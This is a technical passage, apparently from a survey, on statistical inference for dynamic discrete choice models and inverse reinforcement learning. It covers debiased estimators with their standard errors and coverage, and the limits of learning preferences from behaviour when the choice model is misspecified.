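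### Estimating λ and splitting the data

To estimate λ, the analyst can use either learning method with time reversed. In each round of AVI, the algorithm predicts last period's λ from the current state and action. LSTD has a closed form, which uses the transpose of the matrix that gave the weights for h:

λ̂(s,a) = −φ(s,a)·Eₙ[(φ − βφ′)φᵀ]⁻¹ Eₙ[φ m]

Here Eₙ is the sample average, φ contains the basis functions at the current state and action, and φ′ contains them at the next. The complete procedure uses cross-fitting:

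1. Split the agents at random into two halves.
2. In each half, estimate the choice probabilities, h and g, and use them to compute a plug-in estimate of θ.
3. In each half, use these results to estimate λ.
4. In each half, find the θ that sets the average corrected score to zero, taking the choice probabilities, h, g, λ and the plug-in θ in the correction from the other half.
5. Average the two estimates of θ.

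Step 4 is no harder than ordinary pseudo-likelihood estimation, because the average correction is a fixed number after the earlier steps and the pseudo-likelihood is concave in θ.

The split is essential with LSTD. Without it, the correction would be exactly zero, as Adusumilli and Eckardt point out in an earlier version of their paper. This is because LSTD chooses its weights to make the temporal-difference errors uncorrelated with every basis function in the sample, and λ̂ is a combination of those same functions. Other learners have a milder form of this problem because they fit some of the noise in their own sample, which makes the errors there look too small.

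With plain LSTD, plug-in estimates can sometimes converge at the rate 1/√n even when states are continuous, although Adusumilli and Eckardt write that they converge more slowly. By the same algebra, the first-order shift in the average score, −E[m e], also equals −E[λδ]. If h and g share a basis, then with unlimited data LSTD makes δ uncorrelated with every function in it, so any part of λ that the basis can represent contributes nothing. The rest is at most the basis's error in representing λ times the typical size of the average δ, a product of two small errors. The plug-in estimate can therefore converge at the rate 1/√n if this product and the squared sampling error in the weights both shrink faster than 1/√n. A random forest trained by AVI has no comparable protection. Even with LSTD, the usual pseudo-likelihood standard error would be too small, because it ignores sampling noise in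 the weights.

### The theorem and its standard errors

Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that the corrected estimate is asymptotically normal:

√n (θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, I⁻¹ Ω I⁻¹), with I = E[m mᵀ] and Ω = E[ζ ζᵀ]

For the standard errors, the analyst replaces both expectations with sample averages, again using cross-fitting.

The formula becomes clearer if we evaluate δ at the true value function. Since Q(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′) equals V(s′) for every action, δ = β{V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s,a]}. It reflects only luck in the transitions and is uncorrelated with the score, so the variance splits into two parts:

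I⁻¹ Ω I⁻¹ = I⁻¹ + I⁻¹ E[δ² λ λᵀ] I⁻¹

The first part is the variance the estimate would have if the analyst knew h and g. The second is the variance added by learning the transitions from the data, which a standard error taken directly from the pseudo-likelihood omits. In the original machine example the transitions are certain, so the second part is zero. If a new machine stays new half the time when the owner keeps it, the second part adds 4.5 per cent to the variance of the estimated wear cost and 1.8 per cent to that of the replacement cost.

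The theorem assumes a correct choice model with a known β and a reward that is linear in known features. The states must lie in a bounded region. It also has four more specific conditions:

- θ is identified, which requires that no weighted combination of the components of h is equal across actions in every state.
- Every choice probability is above some fixed positive number in every state.
- The data come from the long-run distribution of states and actions.
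- The errors in ĥ, ĝ, π̂ and λ̂ all shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

The second condition can be hard to meet in practice. Rust's bus records contain no replacements of nearly new engines, so the probability of replacing one is close to zero, and estimates of its logarithm are very unstable.

The correction needs the third condition because its derivation relies on the next state and action having the same distribution as the current ones. The distributions differ in a short panel where every bus starts with a new engine. An analyst would then have to multiply the second term of the backward recursion by how often the state-action pair occurs as the next pair, divided by how often it occurs as the current pair.

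The theorem also requires all agents to have the same θ. Adusumilli and Eckardt extend their estimator to a fixed number of unobserved types of agent, but they describe that version without the correction. They say adding it would be straightforward but would take more computing time.

### Where the n^(−1/4) condition comes from

The correction removes the first-order effect of the errors. The remaining bias is of the order of their squares, plus the error in λ̂ times the errors in the other functions. If all the errors shrink like n^(−1/4), this bias shrinks like n^(−1/2), the same rate as the standard error, so the errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4) for the bias to become negligible. The table shows the orders of magnitude for a million observations, when the standard error is 0.001. It ignores constants and assumes all errors are the same size.

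| Rate | Error | Plug-in bias | Corrected bias | Coverage of corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 95% |
| n^(−1/4) | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 83% |
| n^(−1/5) | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 2% |

The correction therefore works with a learner that converges slowly, but not arbitrarily slowly. For neural networks trained by AVI, Adusumilli and Eckardt write that the condition holds if the functions have at least as many continuous derivatives as there are state variables. Strictly, the functions need more derivatives than that, because with equal numbers the error bound is n^(−1/4) multiplied by logarithmic factors. Reaching n^(−1/3) takes more than twice as many derivatives as variables, so more than ten for a model with five state variables. This smoothness is a strong assumption that an analyst can't verify from the data.

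The condition on λ̂ is the hardest to establish, because λ̂ is computed from ĥ, ĝ and the plug-in θ and is affected by their errors. The proof is simplest if the analyst splits the data into three parts and estimates λ on a part not used for the other estimates. The recommended algorithm splits the data only in half, and proving the condition then requires much stronger assumptions.

The nested fixed point algorithm is more precise than the corrected estimator when the transition probabilities are known. If the analyst has to estimate them using a formula, that advantage shrinks as the formula gains parameters, and eventually the corrected estimator becomes more precise. Adusumilli and Eckardt conjecture, but do not prove, that their estimator has the smallest possible variance when the transitions are completely unknown.

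### A test with simulated firms

The correction did not help in the main simulation, the single-firm entry model in which a coarse grid had a total mean squared error of 1.109. LSTD used 16 basis functions (17 for the entry costs), and AVI used a random forest with 20 rounds.

| Method | Total mean squared error, plain | Total mean squared error, corrected | Seconds per dataset, plain | Seconds per dataset, corrected |
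|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTD | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.33 | 3.70 |
| AVI | 0.067 | 0.097 | 44.69 | 76.55 |

Adusumilli and Eckardt explain that there was very little bias to remove, while cross-fitting made the estimates more variable. In their results, squared bias accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total error of plain LSTD and 5 per cent of that of plain AVI. They suggest that using more than two folds would probably reduce the extra variance, but would take longer.

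They also suggest that the bias may be small because the model is unusually simple. The only state variable the firm controls is whether it was in the market last period. A specialised method for such models, developed by Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan, had an error of 0.068 and took about one second. The simulation is also an easy case because each of the other five state variables takes only six values in the simulated data, although the estimators treat them as continuous.

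The uncorrected AVI estimates were more biased in the earlier version of the paper, where Adusumilli and Eckardt ran AVI for 70 rounds on 250 datasets from the same model. One entry-cost parameter, with a true value of 1, averaged 1.27 without the correction and 1.15 with it. The correction also lowered the total mean squared error from 0.257 to 0.221. For LSTD, which used 42 basis functions in that version, the correction raised the total from 0.099 to 0.168. It also made the bias worse for most of the parameters, probably because half of the data is too little to estimate so many weights well. Together, the two versions suggest that the correction helps when the learner has substantial bias and otherwise increases the error.

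Coverage, meaning how often the intervals contain the true values, is a better test of a method designed to give valid intervals than mean squared error. The main results don't report coverage, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough check on the damage from bias. In the newer simulation, the largest bias of LSTD or AVI, plain or corrected, was 0.31 standard deviations, for the fixed cost under plain AVI. If the estimates are roughly normal and the standard errors are right, this would lower the coverage of a 95 per cent interval only to about 94 per cent. In the earlier simulation, the entry-cost estimate that averaged 1.27 was off by 1.3 standard deviations, which would lower coverage to about 74 per cent. With the correction, the bias was 0.6 standard deviations and coverage would be about 91 per cent. In theory, the plain and corrected methods also differ in whether their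 standard errors are right.

An open-source implementation leaves the same gap. The econirl documentation page *TD-CCP* reports a test on a deliberately hard problem with six parameters and 40 simulated datasets. The average estimates are all within about 0.012 of the true values, but the 95 per cent ranges run from roughly −1.5 to 1.5. If these ranges describe the spread of the estimates, an average of 40 should typically miss by about 0.1, so the reported averages are surprisingly close to the true values. The page does not explain this or report how often the confidence intervals contained the true values.

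### Related corrections

Victor Chernozhukov, Whitney Newey and Vira Semenova independently found a similar correction in *Welfare Analysis in Dynamic Models* (2019). They began with a simpler quantity, a weighted average of the value function, such as the average welfare of a population. Adusumilli and Eckardt describe this correction as also working backwards in time.

The machine example shows why we can calculate such an average in either direction. The long-run average of V is −4.51. The analyst can work forwards by learning V in each state and taking the average. The backward calculation uses rewards instead of the value function. Each period's reward counts once towards the value of the current period, β times towards that of the period before, β² times towards the one before that, and so on. With β = 0.9, the total weight is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The average reward per period, including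 the shocks, is −0.451, and ten times this is −4.51. A corrected estimate combines the two calculations and is right if either the value function or the weights are right.

Later versions of their paper extend the method to quantities that are nonlinear in the value function, including the score for θ. They call the backward weights a "dynamic dual representation". For nonlinear quantities, the correction removes only the first-order effect of errors in the value function.

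Some models need no backward recursion. In a model with "finite dependence", the agent can follow either of two current actions with later actions that lead to the same distribution of states within a few periods. Everything after that point cancels when the two actions are compared. The machine model has this property because replacing the machine next period makes it new whatever the owner does now. Its value gap is therefore log(q/p), where q is the probability of replacing a worn machine and p is the probability of replacing a new one. A similar simplification applies if one action ends the problem, such as leaving a market for good.

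The analyst then needs only choice probabilities, but errors in them become more serious. Using 0.459 instead of 0.409 for q in the value gap gives an estimated replacement cost of 2.104, whereas the same mistake in the pseudo-likelihood gave 2.005. The entropy argument doesn't apply here because log(q/p) contains the log probability of one action, not an average over the actions the owner takes. In 2022, Chernozhukov, Newey and three co-authors derived a correction for this case in a paper that also supplies the general theory behind Adusumilli and Eckardt's theorem.

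Finite dependence makes estimation simpler, but it seldom holds in games, where a firm's action today changes what its rivals do next. Adusumilli and Eckardt extend their correction to games by computing a separate λ for each player and splitting the data by market. They did not apply the correction in their five-firm simulation, where the estimated effect of competition was as little as half its true size, so it is unknown whether it would have removed that bias.

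## Can inference be valid when the reward has no fixed formula?

Adusumilli and Eckardt's theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the cost of running a bus rises faster and faster with mileage but the analyst models it as a straight line, the estimates converge to pseudo-true values. The flexible rewards used in IRL avoid this problem, but they have no short list of parameters for which to report standard errors. In work first posted in December 2025, van der Laan and colleagues obtain confidence intervals without assuming a formula for the reward. They rewrite the quantities an analyst usually wants in terms of the agent's policy and the transition probabilities, which can be estimated directly from the data.

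### The log of the policy as a reward

Of the many rewards that explain the same choices, the one whose value function is zero in every state needs almost no calculation:

r₀(s,a) = log π(a|s)

With a value function of zero, Q(s,a) is just log π(a|s), and the soft Bellman equation gives

V(s) = log Σ exp{log π(a|s)} = log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0

as required. Van der Laan and colleagues call this reward a pseudo-reward. In the machine example it looks quite unlike the true reward.

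| | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Pseudo-reward | −0.227 | −1.596 | −0.526 | −0.895 |

The pseudo-reward differs from the true reward by c(s) − βE[c(s′) | s, a], where c is minus the owner's true value function. Every change of this form preserves the differences in value between policies.

For example, starting from a new machine, never replacing it is worth −9 under the true reward, and replacing every worn machine is worth −9.474. Under the pseudo-reward, the values are −4.957 and −5.430. The difference is 0.474 under both rewards, up to rounding. An analyst who only wants to compare policies can therefore fit a classifier to the choices, take logs of the fitted probabilities and evaluate each policy, without running an IRL algorithm. The comparison is valid only for the discount factor and transition probabilities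 that the agent faced.

### From the log policy to a specific reward

An analyst who wants the cost itself, or a prediction for a changed environment, has to add a normalisation. If the average reward under a reference policy μ is fixed at a known g(s) in each state, one further Bellman equation gives the reward:

Q_μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + β E[ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q_μ(s′,a′) | s, a ]

r(s,a) = Q_μ(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q_μ(s,b) + g(s)

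Q_μ is the value of taking action a and following μ from then on, when the reward is log π − g. In the machine example, replacement is the reference action and g = −2. Q_μ is 6.04 for keeping a new machine and 4.04 for replacing it, so the reward for keeping it is 6.04 − 4.04 − 2 = 0. For a worn machine, the values are 5.74 and 4.74, so the reward for keeping it is 5.74 − 4.74 − 2 = −1.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns these equations into an algorithm called GenPQR, for "generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward":

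1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the log of its predicted probabilities.
2. Estimate Q_μ by repeated regressions. Each round predicts log π̂ − g plus β times the current estimate at the next state, averaged over the actions μ would take there.
3. Insert the result into the formula for r.

The second step resembles AVI, but μ is generally not the policy that produced the data. The guarantee that temporal-difference methods remain stable on the agent's own behaviour therefore does not apply. The error bounds for GenPQR also depend on how well the data cover the states and actions that μ would visit.

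GenPQR generalises Deep PQR, which Sinong Geng and colleagues published in 2020. Deep PQR also estimates the policy first, then a value function and then the reward, but it needs an anchor action with a known reward. It estimates the anchor's value only from observations in which the agent took that action, so its estimates are less accurate when those observations are rare. In one simulation with 2,500 trajectories, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 reduced anchor observations from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, Deep PQR's mean squared error was above 4, while GenPQR's was below 0.5. When the anchor was common, the errors were much closer, at 0.70 for Deep PQR and 0.60 for GenPQR.

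The theory behind GenPQR bounds the typical error in the reward. Under ideal coverage, the bound is the error in Q̂_μ plus 1/(1 − β) times the error in log π̂, so when β = 0.95 the error in log π̂ is multiplied by 20. Like the accuracy bounds for other IRL methods, this bound does not give the distribution of the error, so we cannot calculate a standard error from it.

### How one observation affects an estimate

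Van der Laan and colleagues compute standard errors from influence functions. The influence of an observation is the rate at which an estimate changes as that observation's weight increases. For a sample average, it is the observation minus the mean. For more complicated estimates, the error in large samples is approximately the average influence of the n observations, so the standard error is the standard deviation of the influences divided by √n.

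Different estimators of the same quantity can have different influence functions. The influence function with the smallest variance is called the efficient influence function, and its variance divided by n is the efficiency bound. No well-behaved estimator can have a smaller variance in large samples unless it uses additional assumptions.

Suppose the analyst wants the value of a policy π₁ under the pseudo-reward. Let V₁ and Q₁ be its value functions, and let ρ(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to s under π₁, divided by the share of observations in s. Apart from a term for variation in starting states, the efficient influence of one observation is the sum of two components:

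- policy: ρ(s) { π₁(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1 }
- transitions: ρ(s) π₁(a|s)/π(a|s) { log π(a|s) + β V₁(s′) − Q₁(s,a) }

The policy component accounts for sampling error in the estimated choice probabilities, which matters because their logs serve as the reward. The transition component is a weighted temporal-difference error. It reflects randomness in the agent's next state and also appears when researchers evaluate policies with observed rewards.

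Suppose we have 2,000 observations of the machine owner, half in each state, and π₁ is the policy of never replacing, starting from a new machine. The machine is new for one period and then worn for 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted periods. Dividing each by one half, the share of observations in that state, gives ρ(new) = 2 and ρ(worn) = 18. The transitions are deterministic, so only the policy component remains.

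| Observation | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.5 | −2 | 12.4 | −18 |

One more observation of the owner keeping a worn machine would raise the estimate by about 12.4/2,000, or 0.006. The influences have a variance of 112.5, so the standard error is √(112.5/2,000) = 0.24. The delta method gives the same standard error.

A similar calculation gives a standard error of 0.42 for the difference between never replacing and replacing every worn machine. The true difference is 0.474, and a typical 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.35 to 1.30, so 2,000 decisions are too few to tell which policy is better. The two-parameter cost formula would give exactly the same interval, because it can match any pair of replacement probabilities and so adds no information.

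### The correction and its conditions

The estimator first calculates the quantity of interest from π̂ and the other estimated functions, then adds the average of the estimated influence components. This average serves the same purpose as the correction for parametric rewards, but it needs a separate term for errors in the choice probabilities because they enter the reward directly. The table shows the estimated value of never replacing the machine when the analyst has unlimited data and everything is correct except the probability of replacing a worn machine. The true value is −4.96.

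| Probability used (truth 0.409) | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.459 | −5.75 | −4.92 |
| 0.509 | −6.62 | −4.79 |

Doubling the error in the probability roughly doubles the uncorrected bias, from 0.80 to 1.67, and roughly quadruples the corrected bias, from 0.04 to 0.16. Small errors therefore have a negligible effect on the corrected estimate.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is asymptotically normal and reaches the efficiency bound. For the value of a given policy, the main conditions are:

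- The agent follows the softmax rule with a known β.
- The trajectories are independent, and the policy and transition probabilities stay the same over time.
- Every action has a probability above some fixed positive number in every state. The densities of states and transitions also have positive lower bounds and finite upper bounds.
- The error in log π̂ shrinks faster than n^(−1/4).
- Let E be the typical size of the error that Q̂₁ leaves in its Bellman equation. The product of E and the error in ρ̂, and the product of E and the error in log π̂, both shrink faster than 1/√n.
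- The analyst estimates these functions on different trajectories from those used for the final average, for instance by cross-fitting.

Because the fifth condition concerns products, one good estimate can make up for a poor one. If the error in ρ̂ shrinks only like n^(−1/6), E only needs to shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The curse of dimensionality remains even without a reward formula, because the policy is still a function of every state variable. An analyst can learn the policy at these rates only if it is smooth or has some other simple structure.

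The overlap condition is also demanding. Read literally, it excludes both the machine example, where keeping a machine never makes it new, and Rust's buses, whose mileage rises by at most two intervals a month. The influence function still gave the correct standard error for the machine, so the condition on transitions is stronger than necessary in at least some cases. The condition on actions matters more in practice. If the owner replaced new machines only 1 per cent of the time, evaluating a policy that always replaces them would give each of those replacements a weight of 100, and a few choices would dominate the estimate.

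### What receives an interval

The theory covers single numbers, or short lists of them, that depend smoothly on the policy and the transitions. Van der Laan and colleagues derive intervals for the following:

- the value of a given policy under the pseudo-reward, and hence the difference between two policies;
- the value an agent would obtain by choosing again from a restricted set of actions;
- policy values under a normalised reward, including values that use a different discount factor from the agent's;
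- the coefficients of the best linear approximation to a normalised reward.

The last item is closest to what structural estimation reports. An analyst could regress the normalised reward for bus engines on mileage and an indicator for replacement, and get an interval for the replacement coefficient. This coefficient is the usual structural parameter if the linear formula is right. Otherwise, it still summarises the reward, but its value depends on how the analyst weights the states and actions.

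The method gives no confidence interval for the reward function as a whole. With continuous states, only observations near a particular mileage help estimate the reward there, and that neighbourhood has to shrink as the sample grows to keep the bias small. The error therefore shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, and an influence function for the reward at a single mileage would need infinite variance. An average of the reward over many states avoids this problem because all the observations contribute to the estimate.

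Predictions for a changed environment have a further source of error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies an analyst who learns a reward in one environment and uses it to find a good policy in another. If the analyst estimates the reward first and then treats it as known, errors left in the first environment's Bellman equation affect the new value function in direct proportion. Hao and colleagues remove this first-order effect by solving the equations for both environments together. They prove bounds on the error in the new value function and on the resulting loss of reward. These bounds are again accuracy guarantees, and the main analysis assumes that the expert's policy is known.

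### Coverage in simulations

Van der Laan and colleagues tested two of their intervals on simulated data with two continuous state variables, four actions and β = 0.9. One target was the value of a fixed policy. The other was the value an agent obtains when it can no longer use one of the actions and chooses less randomly among the rest. Each row of the table summarises 300 simulated datasets.

| Target | Observations | Uncorrected bias | Corrected bias | Coverage of 95% interval |
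|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
| Fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Restricted agent | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Restricted agent | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Restricted agent | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

Coverage measured on 300 datasets typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance, so 90.0 and 91.3 per cent indicate real but modest undercoverage. The correction matters most in the largest samples. With 10,000 observations, the uncorrected bias is 1.7 standard deviations for the fixed policy and 2.2 for the restricted agent. If the estimates are roughly normal, intervals of the right width around the uncorrected estimates would cover the true values only about 60 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively.

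These results are more informative than the simulations of Adusumilli and Eckardt's correction, which did not report coverage in the main tables. But the test was easy in one important respect, because the researchers fitted exactly the model that generated the true policy, a multinomial logit with quadratic terms. The results therefore do not show what happens when a flexible classifier has to learn the policy. They also do not test the intervals for normalised rewards or linear coefficients.

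### Removing an option

Van der Laan and colleagues applied the method to two older studies. The first concerns employed men with short illnesses, who decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. The data cover 731 illnesses and 5,356 days from a 1987 American survey. Following a 1998 study by Gilleskie, the researchers asked what would happen if patients could not see a doctor in the first three days. The table shows how three of the estimates depend on the assumed discount factor, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

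| | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in discounted doctor visits | −0.23 [−0.25, −0.20] | −0.23 [−0.25, −0.20] | −0.23 [−0.26, −0.20] |
| Change in policy value | 0.38 [0.31, 0.46] | 0.38 [0.29, 0.47] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.53] |
| Reward for staying at home without a visit, on the first day | 0.18 [−0.08, 0.43] | 0.46 [0.15, 0.77] | 0.86 [0.35, 1.37] |

The predicted fall in visits barely depends on the discount factor, β. The estimate in the third row does depend on β, and also on a normalisation that sets the reward for working without a visit to zero. With β = 0 that estimate is −0.41, with an interval from −0.57 to −0.24, so the assumed discount factor determines whether staying at home appears better or worse than working.

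The intervals in the second row may be valid, but they do not measure patients' welfare, because policy value in these calculations leaves out the shocks. They therefore do not show that patients would be better off if they couldn't see a doctor. In the machine example, forbidding replacement raises the value without shocks from −10.13 to −9, because the owner no longer pays for replacements. It lowers the owner's total including shocks from −4.04 to −9, because the owner can no longer take advantage of favourable shocks. If the shocks are real, removing an option can never raise the total that includes them.

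The second application follows Hotz and Miller's study of contraception, with 2,104 couples and 10,441 couple-years. Removing sterilisation as an option changes expected discounted births by −0.006 when β is 0.90, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006. Most couples who would have chosen sterilisation switch to temporary contraception. This prediction relies on extrapolation, because couples who were sterilised left the sample and their later choices have to be inferred from those of other couples with the same recorded characteristics.

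### Whether the efficiency result settles the earlier conjecture

Adusumilli and Eckardt conjecture that their corrected estimator has the smallest possible variance when the transitions are unknown. Van der Laan and colleagues' bound does not settle this, because it applies to a reward without a formula, and a formula adds information. In Rust's model, two cost parameters determine the replacement probabilities at 90 levels of mileage, so observations at one level help predict choices at another. An estimator that uses this restriction can have a variance below the bound for an unrestricted reward. The bounds with and without a formula coincide when the formula can match any choice probabilities, as in the machine example.

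There is also some reason to doubt the conjecture. With finitely many states, unknown transition probabilities are a finite list of parameters, and Adusumilli and Eckardt note that full maximum likelihood is then more precise than their estimator. In the abstract of a 2019 version of their paper, they called the estimator efficient with discrete states, but that claim is absent from the 2025 abstract.

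The loss of precision may be tiny. Suppose the analyst in the machine example knows the wear cost but has to estimate the replacement cost and the probability that a new machine stays new when kept, whose true value is one half. With equal numbers of decisions in each state, the classical formulas imply that full maximum likelihood would reduce the variance of the estimated replacement cost by only about 0.03 per cent. Neither group of researchers derives the bound for a linear reward with continuous states, so the conjecture remains open for that case.

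## What do the guarantees mean for people who do not fit the choice model?

Every confidence interval so far depends on the same assumptions about the agent. The agent knows how likely each next state is, discounts the future by a constant β that the analyst also knows, receives a fresh Gumbel shock for each action in each period, and chooses optimally. Rawat and Rust describe rationality as an assumption that both fields share. Real people forget things, put off unpleasant tasks and misjudge risks, so the model is at best roughly right.

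When the model is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges. Its limit, called the pseudo-true value, is the θ whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states in the data. Halbert White showed in 1982 how to correct the standard errors for this. The corrected interval is valid for the pseudo-true value, so it describes the softmax agent who most resembles the person but may not describe the person.

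The pseudo-true value can also depend on how the analyst gathers and processes the data. A sample with more high-mileage buses gives more weight to behaviour at high mileage, so the analyst may infer different preferences for the same manager. Bugni and Ura point out that different estimators generally converge to different pseudo-true values, which may have little to do with the real parameter.

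### Three kinds of owner the model misdescribes

The machine example shows how large these errors can be. Suppose the wear cost is 1 and the replacement cost is 2, as before, but the owners differ from the model in one of three ways:

- Present bias. The owner gives everything after today only 70 per cent of its usual weight, and wrongly expects to be more patient from tomorrow on.
- Wrong beliefs. The owner thinks that a new machine has an even chance of staying new when kept. In fact it always becomes worn.
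- Differences between people. Half of the owners have a replacement cost of 1 and half have a replacement cost of 3. The analyst treats them as identical.

The analyst fits the usual model with β = 0.9 and the correct transitions, then predicts the effect of a permanent subsidy of 0.5 per replacement. The table gives results for unlimited data. Its last three columns show the long-run share of decisions that are replacements.

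| Owners | Estimated wear cost | Estimated replacement cost | Before subsidy | Predicted with subsidy | Actual with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | 1.00 | 2.00 | 33.9% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Present bias | 1.00 | 2.22 | 30.6% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.45 | 2.45 | 36.5% | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Two types | 0.39 | 1.13 | 34.6% | 44.6% | 41.8% |

The fitted model reproduces the replacement rates for new and worn machines exactly in every row. The present-biased owner's procrastination appears in the model as a higher replacement cost. The owner with wrong beliefs replaces worn machines more often because new ones seem so durable, and the analyst concludes that this owner strongly dislikes running worn machines.

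The two types cause the largest error because their shares differ across states. Owners with low replacement costs replace often, so they own 71 per cent of the new machines but only 39 per cent of the worn ones. This raises the average replacement rate for new machines and lowers it for worn ones, so wear seems to matter much less than it does to any individual owner.

A hidden state variable that persists has a similar effect. If a manager knows that certain engines are unusually sound and keeps them longer, those engines will be overrepresented at high mileage. An analyst who can't see their condition will underestimate the effect of mileage. The shocks are then correlated over time, and Rust's test detected such correlation in most of his bus groups.

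As with a fixed approximation error, more data make the intervals more misleading. For the present-biased owner, the typical 95 per cent interval for the replacement cost is 1.93 to 2.52 with 1,000 decisions in each state. With 10,000, it is 2.13 to 2.32, which excludes the true value of 2. A reader given only the estimate of 2.22 might wonder how reliable it is, but a reader who also sees the narrow interval might wrongly rule out 2.

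The corrections for learned value functions don't help either. LSTD uses the states that actually followed each choice, which assumes that the owner expected those states as often as they occurred. If the owner's beliefs were wrong, the estimates are biased, and the temporal-difference correction can't remove the bias because it uses the same transitions.

### When a wrong model predicts well

An analyst who compares several models by how well they predict may still choose a wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about IRL as a way to learn human values, describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the actions correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, though, the first model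 would wrongly predict that the person would ignore it.

Steinhardt and Evans accept that a model with the right goals could reasonably be expected to predict better eventually, because a person's real goals should show up in the details of how they work. But they note that linguists once expected models with grammatical trees to predict the next word better than simpler models, and the simpler models won. This precedent shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

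They also simulated the effect of present bias on IRL. Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the algorithm infers how much she values finishing. One version assumes she is optimal apart from softmax noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that.

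After six days of waiting, the first version gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less to Alice than the effort it would take. When she did the work on day nine, its estimate returned only to about its starting value, because it treated her whole record as noise. The second version never gave a high probability that she didn't care. It already included the right bias, but an analyst studying a real person would first have to know which biases to include.

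Steinhardt and Evans describe similar problems with information and memory. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may appear to like walking more than coffee if the algorithm assumes they knew the opening hours. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that people's biases and rewards can't both be learned from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The data reveal only the policy, and every reward function has some planner that turns it into that policy.

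For example, all of these explain the machine owner's replacement rates perfectly:

- The owner has costs of 1 and 2 and plans optimally.
- The owner has the opposite preferences and always chooses the worst option.
- The owner has no preferences and follows a fixed rule out of habit.
- The owner cares only about the present, and each action's reward is the log of its observed probability.

These explanations have very different implications for how to help the owner. The second implies that we should do the opposite of what the owner does, and the third implies that nothing we do matters to the owner.

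We can't rely on a preference for simplicity to rule out the strange explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any program for the sensible explanation contains everything needed to compute the policy. A few extra lines turn it into a program for the habit explanation, in which the planner outputs that policy whatever the reward. The shortest programs for the strange explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the sensible one, and may be shorter.

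A wrong choice model is a different problem from the ambiguity that remains when the model is correct. Observing the same agent in other environments can reduce that ambiguity. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment were available. A model in which Bob values smoking might predict his choices correctly in many situations, but most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, because they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL algorithms would not find a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

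To separate preferences from mistakes, the analyst therefore needs an assumption about how people plan, or evidence other than their choices. Economists usually assume that people plan optimally. They could also ask the machine owner how long new machines last, which would reveal the owner's wrong belief. Steinhardt and Evans mention a proposal to give more weight to choices that people make after careful thought, advice or a trial period, but they think that how to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm is an unsolved problem.

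### How far a small mistake can move the reward

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. The post *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* concludes that IRL may be a feasible way to learn human preferences if the error in the reward is roughly proportional to the error in the model, and that otherwise "we should probably give up on IRL".

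Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this question in a series of papers. Some mistakes are harmless. For example, getting the scale of the shocks wrong multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change how the policies rank. Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are much more serious.

The machine example shows why. Suppose the true β is 0.9 but the analyst uses 0.5. A reward with a wear cost of 1 and a replacement cost of 1.72 then fits the choices. It still fits if the analyst adds k{c(s) − 0.5c(s′)}, where c is 0 for a new machine and 1 for a worn one, and k is any number. With the correct β, adding k{c(s) − 0.9c(s′)} would be harmless. The analyst's term exceeds this one by 0.4k c(s′), which amounts to a bonus of 0.4k for keeping a machine.

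If k is −5, this bonus is −2, and the reward is equivalent to one in which replacing a machine brings a gain of 0.28. Someone who used this reward with the correct β would replace the machine in every period, even when it was not worn. Yet with β set to 0.5, the reward fits the owner's choices exactly. An even smaller mistake in β could do the same damage with a k of larger magnitude. Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this result for behavioural models that leave c undetermined, and also proved that mistakes in the transition probabilities can be equally damaging.

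This worst case depends on leaving k free. The two-parameter cost formula forces k to be zero, which keeps the damage modest. The restrictions that econometricians use to select one reward therefore also limit the effect of a wrong discount factor, but only if those restrictions are correct.

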